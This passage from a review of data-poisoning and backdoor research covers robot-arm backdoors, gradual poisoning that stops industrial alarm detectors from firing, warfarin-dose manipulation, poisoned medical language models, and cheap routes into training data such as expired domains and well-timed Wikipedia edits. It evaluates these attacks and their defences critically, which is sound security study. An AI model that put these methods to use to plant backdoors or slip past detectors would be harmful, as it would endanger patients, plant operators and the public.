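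Huang and colleagues report no real-arm trials of a clean model with the blue cup on the table. This matters most for the first task, because a clean model that mistook the blue cup for the blue bowl would put the cup on the white plate, as the attacker wanted. Leaving that task out hardly changes the result, since the arm completed the attack in 34 of the other 60 trials (57%). In simulation, the researchers did test clean models with the trigger object present, and those models never completed the attacker's task.

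### What an attacker can do without controlling the training

In the white-box attack by Huang and colleagues, the attacker uses the model's internals to adjust the trigger object's surface pattern, size and position until the object draws the model's attention. The attacker then controls the fine-tuning, in which clean and poisoned demonstrations update two separate sets of added parameters. The attacker then merges both sets into one model.

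The separation addresses a conflict between clean and poisoned examples, which adjust the same parameters in ordinary fine-tuning of a robot model. Huang and colleagues found that these adjustments conflicted 68% of the time, and that their method reduced this to 38%. The simple traffic-sign model did not have this problem because clean examples never changed the weight on the trigger.

The low poisoning rate would matter most to an outsider, but in this threat model the attacker controls the training and can add as many poisoned demonstrations as necessary. A low rate would still save the attacker work, and it could help them avoid detection if the customer inspects the data.

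The comparison with GoBA is more useful for judging what an outsider could do, because GoBA requires only poisoned data. Huang and colleagues ran both attacks in simulation at a poisoning rate of 1%. The table gives percentages averaged over four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Model | Clean model fails, trigger present | GoBA model fails, no trigger | GoBA model fails, trigger present | GoBA completes attacker's task | White-box attack completes attacker's task |
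|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 32.3 | 30.9 | 94.2 | 7.7 | 75.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.8 | 18.5 | 79.5 | 17.2 | 79.0 |
| π0 | 8.7 | 10.2 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 78.3 |
| π0.5 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 73.9 | 13.9 | 80.3 |

With GoBA, the arm failed its proper task in 73% to 94% of triggered trials but completed the attacker's task in only 8% to 17%. So an attacker who can poison a small amount of the data but doesn't control training can often make a simulated arm fail, but can rarely make it complete a chosen task.

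In one case that is not visible in the averages, even the disruption was mostly not due to the trigger. On the long tasks, OpenVLA-OFT poisoned with GoBA failed in 41.8% of trials without the trigger object and 43.4% with it. The poisoned model had become worse at the tasks in general, which a developer would notice. The comparison for this model was also uneven, because the white-box attack started with a model already trained extensively on clean demonstrations and the GoBA version did not.

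GoBA also did better in its inventors' own tests. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate from 10% to 2%, which left one poisoned demonstration per task, the simulated arm still completed the attacker's task in 66.5% of trials. At 1%, it did so in 22.9%. Only half of the tasks had a poisoned demonstration at 1%, and the backdoor worked only on those tasks, so its success rate there must have been about 46%. The poor results at 1% therefore partly reflect unpoisoned tasks, and an outsider who can add one demonstration to every task may have a much better chance than the 8% to 17% in the table.

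The white-box attack also worked on tasks that had no poisoned demonstrations. In one test, Huang and colleagues used five poisoned demonstrations from five of the ten tasks, and the model completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials across all ten.

Much of that success came from the design of the trigger. With an ordinary object as the trigger, the full training method had a target success rate of only 20.4%. With the specially designed object and one shared set of added parameters, the rate was 68.8%. An attacker might therefore not need full control of training if a trigger designed on a public model also worked on the victim's fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues do not report testing this, so it remains a guess.

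In none of the real-arm trials described here did an attacker who controlled only the data make an arm complete a chosen task. Guo and colleagues poisoned only the data and caused failures, while Huang and colleagues got a chosen task done but controlled the training. A robot developer would worry most about an outsider who contributes a few recordings and gets a particular movement, but the only evidence for this attack comes from simulation. It would also depend on how easily strangers can add to the public datasets that developers use.

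### From a misplaced cup to an injury

Zhou and colleagues warn that a household robot could pick up a knife and injure someone, and Guo and colleagues warn that an arm could move unpredictably towards people, but their experiments measured neither outcome. The real arms handled toy apples, cups, blocks and tennis balls on a table. An attack counted as successful if, for example, the arm put a blue cup on the wrong plate, which hurts nobody. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report how hard the arm pushed, or any trial with a person within reach.

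A larger arm could run the same kind of model, and one with ten times the moving mass would carry ten times the energy at the same speed. But a larger arm would probably have limits on speed and force that make a dangerous movement harder to carry out. The attacker would have to record demonstrations of that movement on a similar arm, and someone would have to be standing in the arm's path when the trigger appeared. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test new environments or new arrangements of objects, which a robot in a home or warehouse would encounter every day.

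The low target success rates may understate the danger, though, because an arm only has to approach the trigger object to cause a collision. In the simulations by Huang and colleagues, an attack counted as complete only if the arm approached the object, grasped it, lifted it, released it and left it standing stably in the right place. GoBA almost always got the arm to approach the object, and many of its attempts failed only after the arm had lifted it. If the trigger were a worker's glove, an arm that reached for it could hit the worker's hand without grasping anything.

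That example is hypothetical. The trigger objects in these two studies sat on a table until the arm picked them up, whereas a moving hand would look different in every frame. Property damage requires less, because an arm can break a glass by failing to put it down properly, even with nobody nearby.

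## Experiments on industrial and medical data

The attacks on cars and robot arms mostly relied on a trigger. In industry and medicine, a model's output is often a number, such as a drug dose or a forecast of electricity demand, and a wrong number can do harm without any trigger. Other models monitor a physical quantity and raise an alarm when it looks abnormal, and poisoning can prevent the alarm. The danger depends largely on whether the model controls something, gives advice or raises alarms, and on who could catch its mistakes.

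### How retraining can shift an alarm detector

In a water-treatment plant, controllers open valves and start pumps according to sensor readings. If someone falsifies a level sensor's readings so that a full tank appears nearly empty, the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. Some plants therefore run a separate detector that checks whether the readings look normal. The detector doesn't control any valves, so someone in the control room has to respond to its alarms.

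Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, attacked detectors based on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of sensor readings and then reconstructs it. Because it has learned from normal operation, it reconstructs abnormal readings badly. The error at time $k$ is the largest gap between any sensor's reading $x_{k,j}$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}_{k,j}$:

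$$r_k = \max_j \lvert \hat{x}_{k,j} - x_{k,j} \rvert$$

The detector raises an alarm when this error stays above a threshold $\tau$ for several readings in a row.

In this study, operators regularly retrain the detector on recent readings but leave out any that caused an alarm. The attacker therefore can't feed in the final false reading straight away, but can approach it in small steps.

A simplified detector with a single expected water level shows how this works. Suppose it expects 50 cm and raises an alarm if a reading is more than 5 cm away from that. Each retraining moves the expected level halfway towards the latest readings. The attacker reports 55 cm, and the expected level rises to 52.5 cm. A reading of 57.5 cm is now acceptable, and it raises the expected level to 55 cm. After ten rounds the detector expects 75 cm, and a false reading of 80 cm causes no alarm. The number of rounds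 is

$$n = \frac{D - \tau}{\alpha\tau}$$

where $D$ is the distance from the normal level to the final false reading (30 cm here) and $\alpha$ is the share of the gap that each retraining closes (one half). With a threshold of 2.5 cm, the attacker would need 22 rounds.

This simplified detector would eventually raise an alarm at a genuine reading of 50 cm and expose the attack. An autoencoder can learn many patterns at once, so an attacker can make it accept the planned attack while it still accepts normal readings. Kravchik and colleagues counted a poisoning attack as successful only if the detector accepted both.

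Their attacker controls one sensor, whose false readings go to both the controller and the detector. The attacker can't get into the protected network behind the controller but knows the detector's parameters and retraining schedule. These assumptions are hard to reconcile, because the parameters change with every retraining and the detector normally runs inside that protected network. The researchers argue that state-backed groups often attack such plants and may have this knowledge.

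### How much poison the water plants needed

The main data came from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore. The recordings contain 51 values per second for seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Kravchik and colleagues chose seven attacks in which a false level reading would make a tank overflow or run dry, which can damage a pump. They recreated these attacks on the normal recordings because they didn't know the true water levels during the original attacks.

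They counted the poison in samples, each a stretch of signal covering at least one normal cycle of the plant. The simpler of their two methods for calculating the poison succeeded in 25 of 28 combinations of attack and detector setting, using 1 to 39 samples. The more complicated method succeeded in 20.

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) added two more water datasets. The table shows how many samples the simpler method needed, depending on how many consecutive readings the detector examined together.

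| Dataset | 2 readings | 30 readings |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT, water treatment, seven attacks | 1 to 11 | 5 to 39, with one failure |
| BATADAL, simulated water distribution | 1 | 8 |
| WADI, scaled-down water distribution | 1 | Failed |

The WADI attack might come closest to harming people, because its false level reading was meant to increase the amount of chemicals added to the water. The more complicated method succeeded in this attack with 32 samples, even against the detector that used 30 readings.

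The lowest numbers are partly due to a lenient detector. In most tests, the threshold was 0.2, meaning a reading could be off by a fifth of the sensor's normal range without causing an alarm. On the SWaT data, the researchers could lower the threshold to 0.05 without producing false alarms. At a threshold of 0.1, the attacks needed more poison and many of them failed.

A few samples can also take a long time to deliver. In a plant with a daily cycle, 39 samples would take more than five weeks. In that time, an operator might notice something odd, or the process might change enough to make the poison ineffective. In tests on artificial signals, the attacker often needed more poisoned data than original training data.

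The attacker's knowledge of the detector mattered too. Kravchik and colleagues prepared poison for one training algorithm and used it on detectors trained with two others. They report that 40% and 28% of the successful attacks still worked. Their table of individual results lists only 16 successful attacks, half the number given in the text, which would raise those rates to 81% and 56%. When the victim used a different type of neural network, all 70 attempts failed. The poison moved that network's error in the direction the attacker intended, but not far enough to hide the attack.

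### The second attack on the plant

Poisoning the detector only stops it from raising an alarm. The attacker then has to falsify the sensor readings again, for long enough to push the plant into a dangerous state. Researchers can't use recordings to test whether this would work, because the recorded water levels don't respond to false readings.

In a 2022 paper, Kravchik and colleagues attacked the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and, in their version, 20 controllers. They had difficulty finding an attack that was both effective and hard to notice, because the controllers corrected small and medium disturbances, while large false readings caused an immediate safety shutdown. The same false reading could shut the plant down or leave it running, depending on when it began.

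The poison also disturbed the plant, because the controllers reacted to it. After four poisoning samples, the simulated plant shut down more easily than before, so an attacker risked stopping it before the planned attack. To manage this risk, the researchers trained one model to predict how the plant would react and another to predict whether it would shut down. They had between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases per attack for the shutdown model. An attacker couldn't rehearse on a real plant and would need an accurate simulation of it.

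With these aids, all four attacks worked after 4 to 11 poisoning samples. The detector had raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack without poisoning. After poisoning, it raised none in three of the attacks and 71 in the fourth, but those came after the tampering had ended and just before the shutdown.

Every case ended in a safety shutdown, which costs money but is meant to protect people and equipment. The researchers had chosen a shutdown as the goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attacker could have caused a spill or an explosion. To do that, the attacker would have had to get past the automatic safety limits as well as the detector and the operators.

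### Forecasts of electricity demand

Grid operators use demand forecasts to decide how much generating capacity to have ready. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) tests a method of fitting forecasting models to historical demand data that someone has tampered with. The model is a linear regression known as Tao's vanilla benchmark. The simulated attacks raise or lower a chosen percentage of past demand values, picked at random, by a chosen amount. Raised values lead to excessive forecasts and wasted money, while lowered values are meant to cause blackouts.

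The average effect on an ordinary linear regression is easy to calculate, because its forecast is a weighted sum of past demand values. If an attacker changes a random share $k$ of the values by a proportion $p$, then on average

$$\text{poisoned forecast} = (1 + kp) \times \text{clean forecast}$$

Lowering 20% of the values by 30% would therefore lower the forecast by about 6%, so a utility that should prepare for 1,000 megawatts would prepare for 940. The error depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, so doubling the amount of clean data would roughly halve the error. In the backdoor experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

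Targeted changes would probably do more harm than random ones. An attacker could alter only the records of the coldest evenings, when spare capacity is scarce. If those evenings made up 5% of the data, lowering their recorded demand by 30% could reduce the forecast for similar evenings by nearly 30% in a model flexible enough to treat them separately. A defence that works well against random tampering might be less effective against this attack.

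The forecast is advice, and operators can correct it. They see the real demand every day, so they would notice a forecast that is always 6% too low. Reserve power stations can also make up for a moderate error. Operators would have fewer chances to catch an error beforehand if it affected only a few cold evenings.

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes an evasion attack in which someone alters the weather data that a trained forecasting model receives while operators are restoring power after an outage. This can mislead the forecast without any change to the training data, but the attacker, unlike a poisoner, has to be active during the outage.

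Some researchers want to bring models closer to direct control of the grid. In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) studied models that replace a slow calculation of how much each power station should produce. They compared three designs under poisoning, including one that repairs the model's answer afterwards. They measured each plan's cost and its feasibility, meaning whether it respects the grid's technical limits. Feasibility matters more for physical harm, because an infeasible plan could overload equipment if nobody checked it.

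### How false records move a regression line

Warfarin slows blood clotting. Too much can cause dangerous bleeding, too little can allow clots to form, and the right dose varies widely between patients. A regression model can estimate it from a patient's age, genes and other medicines. In its simplest form, with one feature $x$, training finds the slope $w$ and intercept $b$ that give the smallest average squared error

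$$L(w,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(wx_i + b - y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the recorded dose of patient $i$.

In an invented example, a model is fitted to 20 patients, four each at ages 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, whose correct weekly doses are 45, 40, 35, 30 and 25 mg. If $x$ is the number of decades over 40 and $y$ is the dose in mg, the fitted line is $y = 45 - 5x$. An attacker adds two false records of 80-year-olds who take 90 mg. The best-fitting line becomes $y = 40$, so the predicted dose is 40 mg at every age, which is 60% too much for an 80-year-old. Two records can do this because squaring the errors gives points far from the line a large influence on the fit, especially at the end of the age range.

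Anyone who looked at the records might question the doses of 90 mg, but an attacker could instead add four false records of 80-year-olds taking 45 mg, a normal dose for a younger patient. The line then becomes $y = 42.5 - 2.5x$, and the model recommends 32.5 mg for an 80-year-old, still 30% too much. More clean data weakens the attack. If the original dataset had 200 patients instead of 20, the two records of 90 mg would raise the recommended dose for an 80-year-old by only about 2 mg.

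### Warfarin doses from a poisoned model

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) tested a poisoning attack on real warfarin records. They sampled 1,400 records and used a third for training. By their definition of the poisoning rate, 20% corresponds to about 117 false records added to roughly 467 genuine ones. The attack calculated the false records that would most increase the model's overall error, while keeping their values within the range of the training data.

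The table shows how far the recommended doses moved at that rate, for LASSO and ridge, two common forms of linear regression.

| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least, LASSO | Dose changed by at least, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

The paper's text describes 93% as the average dose change for three-quarters of patients, but the reported values are quantiles, so 93% is the smallest change in that group. At a poisoning rate of 8%, or about 41 false records, half of the patients still had their dose changed by about 75% or more.

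A change of more than 100% must be an increase, unless the model recommended a negative dose. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and a 139% increase would raise it to about 72 mg. Only a tenth of patients had originally been assigned more than 52.5 mg.

Nobody took these doses. The model gave advice, and a doctor would have had to prescribe the drug. Many doctors would question 72 mg, and routine blood tests for patients on warfarin would show that their blood was clotting too slowly. A 30% error looks more plausible, so it might do more harm in practice than a 300% error.

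Like other attacks that degrade a whole model, this one would be easy to detect by testing the model on clean records. Jagielski and colleagues left attacks targeting specific patients to future work.

Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the training data and the model, but the attack didn't depend on having the exact records. When they created the poisoned data from a different set of patient records, the error was 9% higher for LASSO and 30% higher for ridge than with the original set. The attacker still had to know the features and the training algorithm. The researchers imagine false records coming from a few compromised devices in a system that collects patients' measurements and adjusts treatment automatically.

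*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested warfarin dosing again, with a poisoning rate of 2%. Even at this rate, the poison caused unacceptable dose recommendations for some patients, but a defence that trims suspicious records considerably reduced the number of patients affected.

### Medical misinformation in training text

Large language models also give medical advice, and their developers train them on far more text than anyone can check. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US patient-safety agency, describes an experiment that Alber, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. They simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. Replacing 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000, was enough to produce models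 that made harmful, false medical statements. The experiment involved no patients.

The 250-document experiment succeeded with even smaller shares of poisoned data on its largest models, but no clean text competed with its trigger. A false claim about a vaccine has to compete with every true statement about that vaccine in the training data. If this competition matters, false claims about rarely discussed drugs should be easier to plant than claims about common ones.

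The harmful models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the poisoning. In NYU Langone's account of the study, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, whose team did the work, blames the models' dependence on "unverified training data".

The proposed protection checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The program picks out the medical claims in an answer, looks for matching links in the graph, and flags claims that have no match. The check caught over 90% of the misinformation, according to *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, an article about the study. The check doesn't require anyone to find the poison in the training data, and it can also catch ordinary mistakes.

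To be practical, the check needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of a model's claims are false and that the check flags 90% of those along with 5% of the true ones. Only about 15% of the flagged claims would be false, and a busy doctor might start to ignore the warnings. A graph can also be out of date, and it may record that a drug treats a disease without showing whether a particular dose suits a particular patient.

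Babatunde Carew, who reviewed the study for JournalFeed, uses medical AI tools to supplement traditional databases and reads their answers critically. A patient who asks a chatbot at home whether to stop taking a medicine may have no one to catch a false answer.

### Hospital models and automatic dosing

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes an attack called BadCLM on language models that read clinical notes and predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The trigger would be digital. If staff used such predictions to decide whom to examine first, a backdoor that made a very ill patient look stable could delay treatment. The prediction affects care only if someone acts on it, and nurses and doctors can see the patient's condition for themselves.

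Poison could reach many hospitals through one shared model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2024 case study on breast cancer, points out that clinical researchers often adapt a publicly available language model to their own task. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) considers both poisoning and attacks through the prompt, which can also corrupt such a model's answers.

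The risk would be greater if a model set the dose and a device delivered it, as in an automatic insulin pump. A wrong output could then reach the patient before a doctor saw it, and only the device's dose limits or an alert patient could stop it. Published poisoning experiments on such devices are hard to find, if there are any. The warfarin results are a poor guide to them, because a pump receives new glucose readings throughout the day and could correct some of its own errors, while a warfarin recommendation stands until the next blood test.

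## Studies of how outsiders can reach training data

In almost every experiment described so far, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that a very large literature assumes an attacker can do the same. They asked whether someone with little money and no inside knowledge could get corrupted examples into large public datasets, and found two ways to do it.

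### Old web addresses with new images

Publishers of many public image datasets release only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, to save storage and avoid copyright trouble. Developers download the images themselves, sometimes years later. If somebody has changed the image at one of those addresses in the meantime, the developers train on an image the publisher never saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

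An attacker can replace images in a training dataset without breaking into a website. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put new images at the old addresses. The researchers studied ten datasets and found images on expired domains in all of them. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, would have cost $60 a year. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M, or 75,000 of the 747 million in COYO-700M.

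Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. In a 2010 dataset of faces, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.3% in the English part of a 2022 LAION collection. New lists are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

Owning a domain helps an attacker only if people still download from it, so the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset, and they recorded more than 800 downloads. Their server returned an error message, so nobody received a false image. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

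The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, and so has to find addresses whose captions already suit the purpose. The attack still worked in a test on a private copy of LAION-400M, where replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. For captioned images, the evidence that outsiders can reach training data is about as strong as ethical research allows, because the researchers owned the addresses and real users requested the images.

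### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Training datasets use snapshots of Wikipedia taken twice a month. A snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the software copied it, including vandalism that editors later undo, often within minutes. The software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Roughly a third of the edits that editors later undid had stayed up for more than an hour.

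The researchers estimated from these two measurements that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they concede that bans and limits on editing would probably stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia. But an attacker may need only 250 poisoned articles in a snapshot, which would take about 3,850 edits at that success rate (250 ÷ 0.065). That is far fewer than the 190,000 web pages in the estimate by Graf and colleagues, though thousands of bad edits within a day would be easy to notice.

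### The fixes and what they cost

A publisher can protect a list of addresses by adding a cryptographic hash for each image. This is a short code calculated from the image file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The developer's download program calculates the code again and discards images that don't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, hashes were added to six of the datasets. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

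Developers still have to turn the option on. Two of the face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six popular download scripts the researchers examined for each dataset checked them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

Developers also have a good reason not to check hashes, because an image's hash changes even when a website only resizes or recompresses it. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Most of the changes were presumably harmless. Requiring matching hashes would discard 62% of the available images to exclude an attacker who might control a fraction of a percent. A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep most of the discarded images, but attackers can design images to match it.

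Publishers can avoid the problem by distributing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a collection distributed this way, which is possible because its images are in the public domain. *Theia* (2026) describes a project that still downloaded pictures of disasters and accidents from the original addresses in a dataset called Incidents1M. The project's program checks that each file has arrived complete and tries another address if it hasn't, but it would accept a complete picture of the wrong thing.

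Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia's articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that Wikimedia adopted either change.

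### Deliberate errors in a web archive

Graf and colleagues later simulated poisoning the wider web through comments on web pages. The success rate was only 0.13%. But developers build text datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and an attack across the whole archive would affect about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to a typical modern dataset.

Some opponents of AI already feed false material to the crawlers that collect training data. Their tools include "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and a service called Poison Fountain, which supplies text and program code with deliberate errors. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl for eight public websites reported to run such tools. They found generated content from three of them, in 564 different documents from the first half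 of 2026. Poison Fountain had supplied 14 of these. FineWeb, a finished training dataset, also contained one tarpit page from 2025.

Zhang and colleagues then ran fresh output from the tools through copies of the filters that dataset builders use. By their hand count, about two-thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples contained errors, yet 93.6% of its code passed, nearly the same share as ordinary code (95.0%). Only 16.4% of the text from one tarpit passed at first, but a trivial change in punctuation raised this to 91.9%. The filters check a document's form, but not whether its content is true or its code works.

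Outside text did enter the archive, but only as fourteen documents with unrelated errors, far fewer than 250 documents that all contain the same trigger. All three websites belonged to the tools' own developers, and nothing from the one independent Poison Fountain installation on the list was found in the archive.

### Which routes lead to machines

Cars and robot arms do not learn mainly from web text or captioned photographs. The table compares the routes by which poisoned data could reach physical systems.

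| Route | Access the attacker needs | Who checks | Physical systems that use it | Evidence of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scraping | An expired domain or a comment account | Automatic filters | Robot models trained partly on web data | Shown for text archives; nearly shown for images |
| Public robot recordings | A free account | Automatic format and quality checks | Mostly small, cheap arms | Anyone can upload; poisoned entry only projected |
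| 3D objects for simulators | A free account | The platform, for malware, copyright and format | Robots trained in simulation | Anyone can upload; poisoned entry assumed |
| Annotation suppliers | A job at the supplier, or control of it | The customer, often by spot checks | Cars and other camera-based systems | Assumed |
| Vehicle fleets | Staged scenes or control of several cars | The manufacturer, which selects the clips | Cars | Assumed; tried in a simulator |
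| Federated learning | Control of many devices | A server that sees updates but not data | Mainly proposals so far | Simulated |
| Insiders | Permission to edit the data | Colleagues and access logs | Potentially all | Assumed |
| Ready-made models | A poisoned source dataset, or a model to publish | The developer who tests the model | Robot arms, experimental driving systems | Assumed |

### Robot recordings from strangers

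Robot developers have published a good deal about where their training data comes from. *SmolVLA* (2025), which describes a small vision-language-action model, lists 481 datasets that volunteers had uploaded to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports using 1,222 such datasets, with 38,059 demonstrations from 377 people, alongside academic recordings and general web data. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on software that many volunteers use, reports that more than half of the datasets volunteers contribute come from one family of low-cost arms. *PDRVLA* (2026) lists successive versions of one community collection, with 55, 117 and then 235 contributors.

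The average contributor to the MolmoAct2 collection supplied about 100 demonstrations. An attacker who wanted to poison 1% of the collection would need about 380, roughly what four average contributors supplied. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) report a laboratory test in which three poisoned demonstrations among 320 clean ones were enough to make a real arm fail every time its instruction contained a trigger word. They calculate that poisoning the same share of the collection behind SmolVLA would take about 230 demonstrations. They did not upload any poisoned demonstrations, and they say it is an open question whether the attack would work at that scale.

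The developers do check what they download. For MolmoAct2, they rejected files with missing or corrupt values, removed datasets that people had recorded only to test a model, and checked the licences. They then automatically scored the quality of three demonstrations from each dataset and kept the dataset if the average was high enough. An average dataset has about 31 demonstrations, so a random sample of three would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of including a single poisoned one. A poisoned demonstration that was sampled might still pass if the arm did the wrong thing smoothly. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* argues more generally that nobody explicitly verifies what the recorded movements mean.

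The SmolVLA developers had another model write new task descriptions because the volunteers' were often poor, which might have stopped this particular attack by accident. The rewriting would probably have removed a strange trigger word from the instruction, but a trigger object in the camera image would have stayed.

Outsiders would find it harder to add data to the older academic collections. Open X-Embodiment, one of the largest, combines more than a million recordings from about 60 datasets, according to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026). Its contributors are mostly research laboratories, so an outsider would need to join one or break into its files. The community collections are easier to reach, but for now they mainly contain recordings of small tabletop robot arms, which can do little damage. That could change, because developers mix these recordings with data from larger robots,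 and the newest community collection in *PDRVLA* already covers 46 types of robot.

### Objects with a false shape

Developers also train robots in simulators filled with 3D models of mugs, drawers and other objects. Each object has a visible shape and a second, simpler shape that the simulator uses to calculate contact. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) changed only the second shape. The robot learned to grasp an object whose contact shape did not match its visible one, and its average success rate on three real objects was 62 percentage points lower than it should have been.

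Access is easy here too. On one simulator's website, outside users had contributed 2,268 of the 3,358 models, and people had downloaded those more than 4.29 million times. The platforms' published review rules cover malware, copyright and file format, but not whether the two shapes agree. However, the downloads don't show that anyone trained a working robot on an outside user's model. This attack also has no trigger, so the robot would fumble objects as soon as it ran on real hardware. A developer who tested it on a few real objects before selling it would see the problem, though not necessarily the cause.

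### Labelling companies and customers' cars

Carmakers and driving companies mostly train on footage from their own test cars or their customers' cars, which keeps strangers out. No commercial driving system appears to have a public list of data sources, labelling firms and checks like those for robots, so outsiders can't tell how strong the controls are.

Several of the driving experiments assume that the attacker works for an annotation supplier, a company that marks lanes, signs and pedestrians in the footage. This is plausible because many people there handle the data, but none of the studies tested it at a real supplier. Annotators also have less control over the data than the experiments sometimes assume. Someone who draws lane markings can't normally add a traffic cone to a picture, but could look for pictures that already contain a suitable object and mislabel those.

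Spot checks help less than one might expect. Han and colleagues misled their lane detection models with 20 poisoned images out of 3,626. If a customer rechecked a random 5% of the images, the chance of seeing at least one of the 20 would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

On average the customer would find just one wrong lane marking, which would look like an honest mistake. Having two companies label every image independently would be a much better check, but it would cost much more.

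An attacker could reach training data through footage from customers' cars, without needing a job that gives access to it. They could stage a scene beside a road, as Patel and colleagues did with billboards in a simulator, and wait for cars to record it. The manufacturer decides which clips to upload and how to label them, so the attacker wouldn't know whether any had been used. Odd scenes may be more likely to be chosen than ordinary ones, because developers look for situations that their models handle badly.

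Systems that learn by imitating human drivers are more exposed, since the driver's steering and braking serve as the labels. A customer could create false examples without editing a file by braking hard whenever a certain object came into view. An attacker would need many such clips to affect the system, and no one appears to have published an attempt.

### Why federated learning is harder to poison than it looked

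In federated learning, the data stay on the users' devices. A server sends the current model to a random selection of $n$ devices, each of which trains it briefly on local data and returns the change $\Delta_k$ in its parameters. The server then adds the average change to the shared model:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k$$

Here $\theta^t$ stands for the parameters in round $t$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Nobody at the server sees the data, which seems to make poisoning easier. Early attack papers reported serious damage, but some assumed the attacker controlled up to a quarter of the devices.

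*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) considers Google's phone keyboard, which learns in this way and has about a billion installations. The attacker would need a quarter of them, or 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1% of devices a realistic upper limit for attackers who only corrupt the data on a device, and 0.01% for those who break into the device and send false updates directly. With 50 devices per round and 0.1% of all devices compromised, only about one round in 20 would include a poisoned device.

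The table gives the accuracy of the shared model, in percent, when the server uses no defence.

| Data | No attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Photographs | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

False updates did noticeable damage, but simple defences were enough to contain it. The server can shrink any update whose overall size exceeds a limit $\tau$, so that no single device can pull the model far:

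$$\Delta_k \to \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

With defences of this kind, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most tests, even when the attacker controlled 1% of the devices. Limiting how much data each device can contribute also worked well against false data. In systems with up to a hundred large participants, such as hospitals, poisoned data had no effect even without a defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unlikely in these systems because the participants are under contract and have professionals maintain their software.

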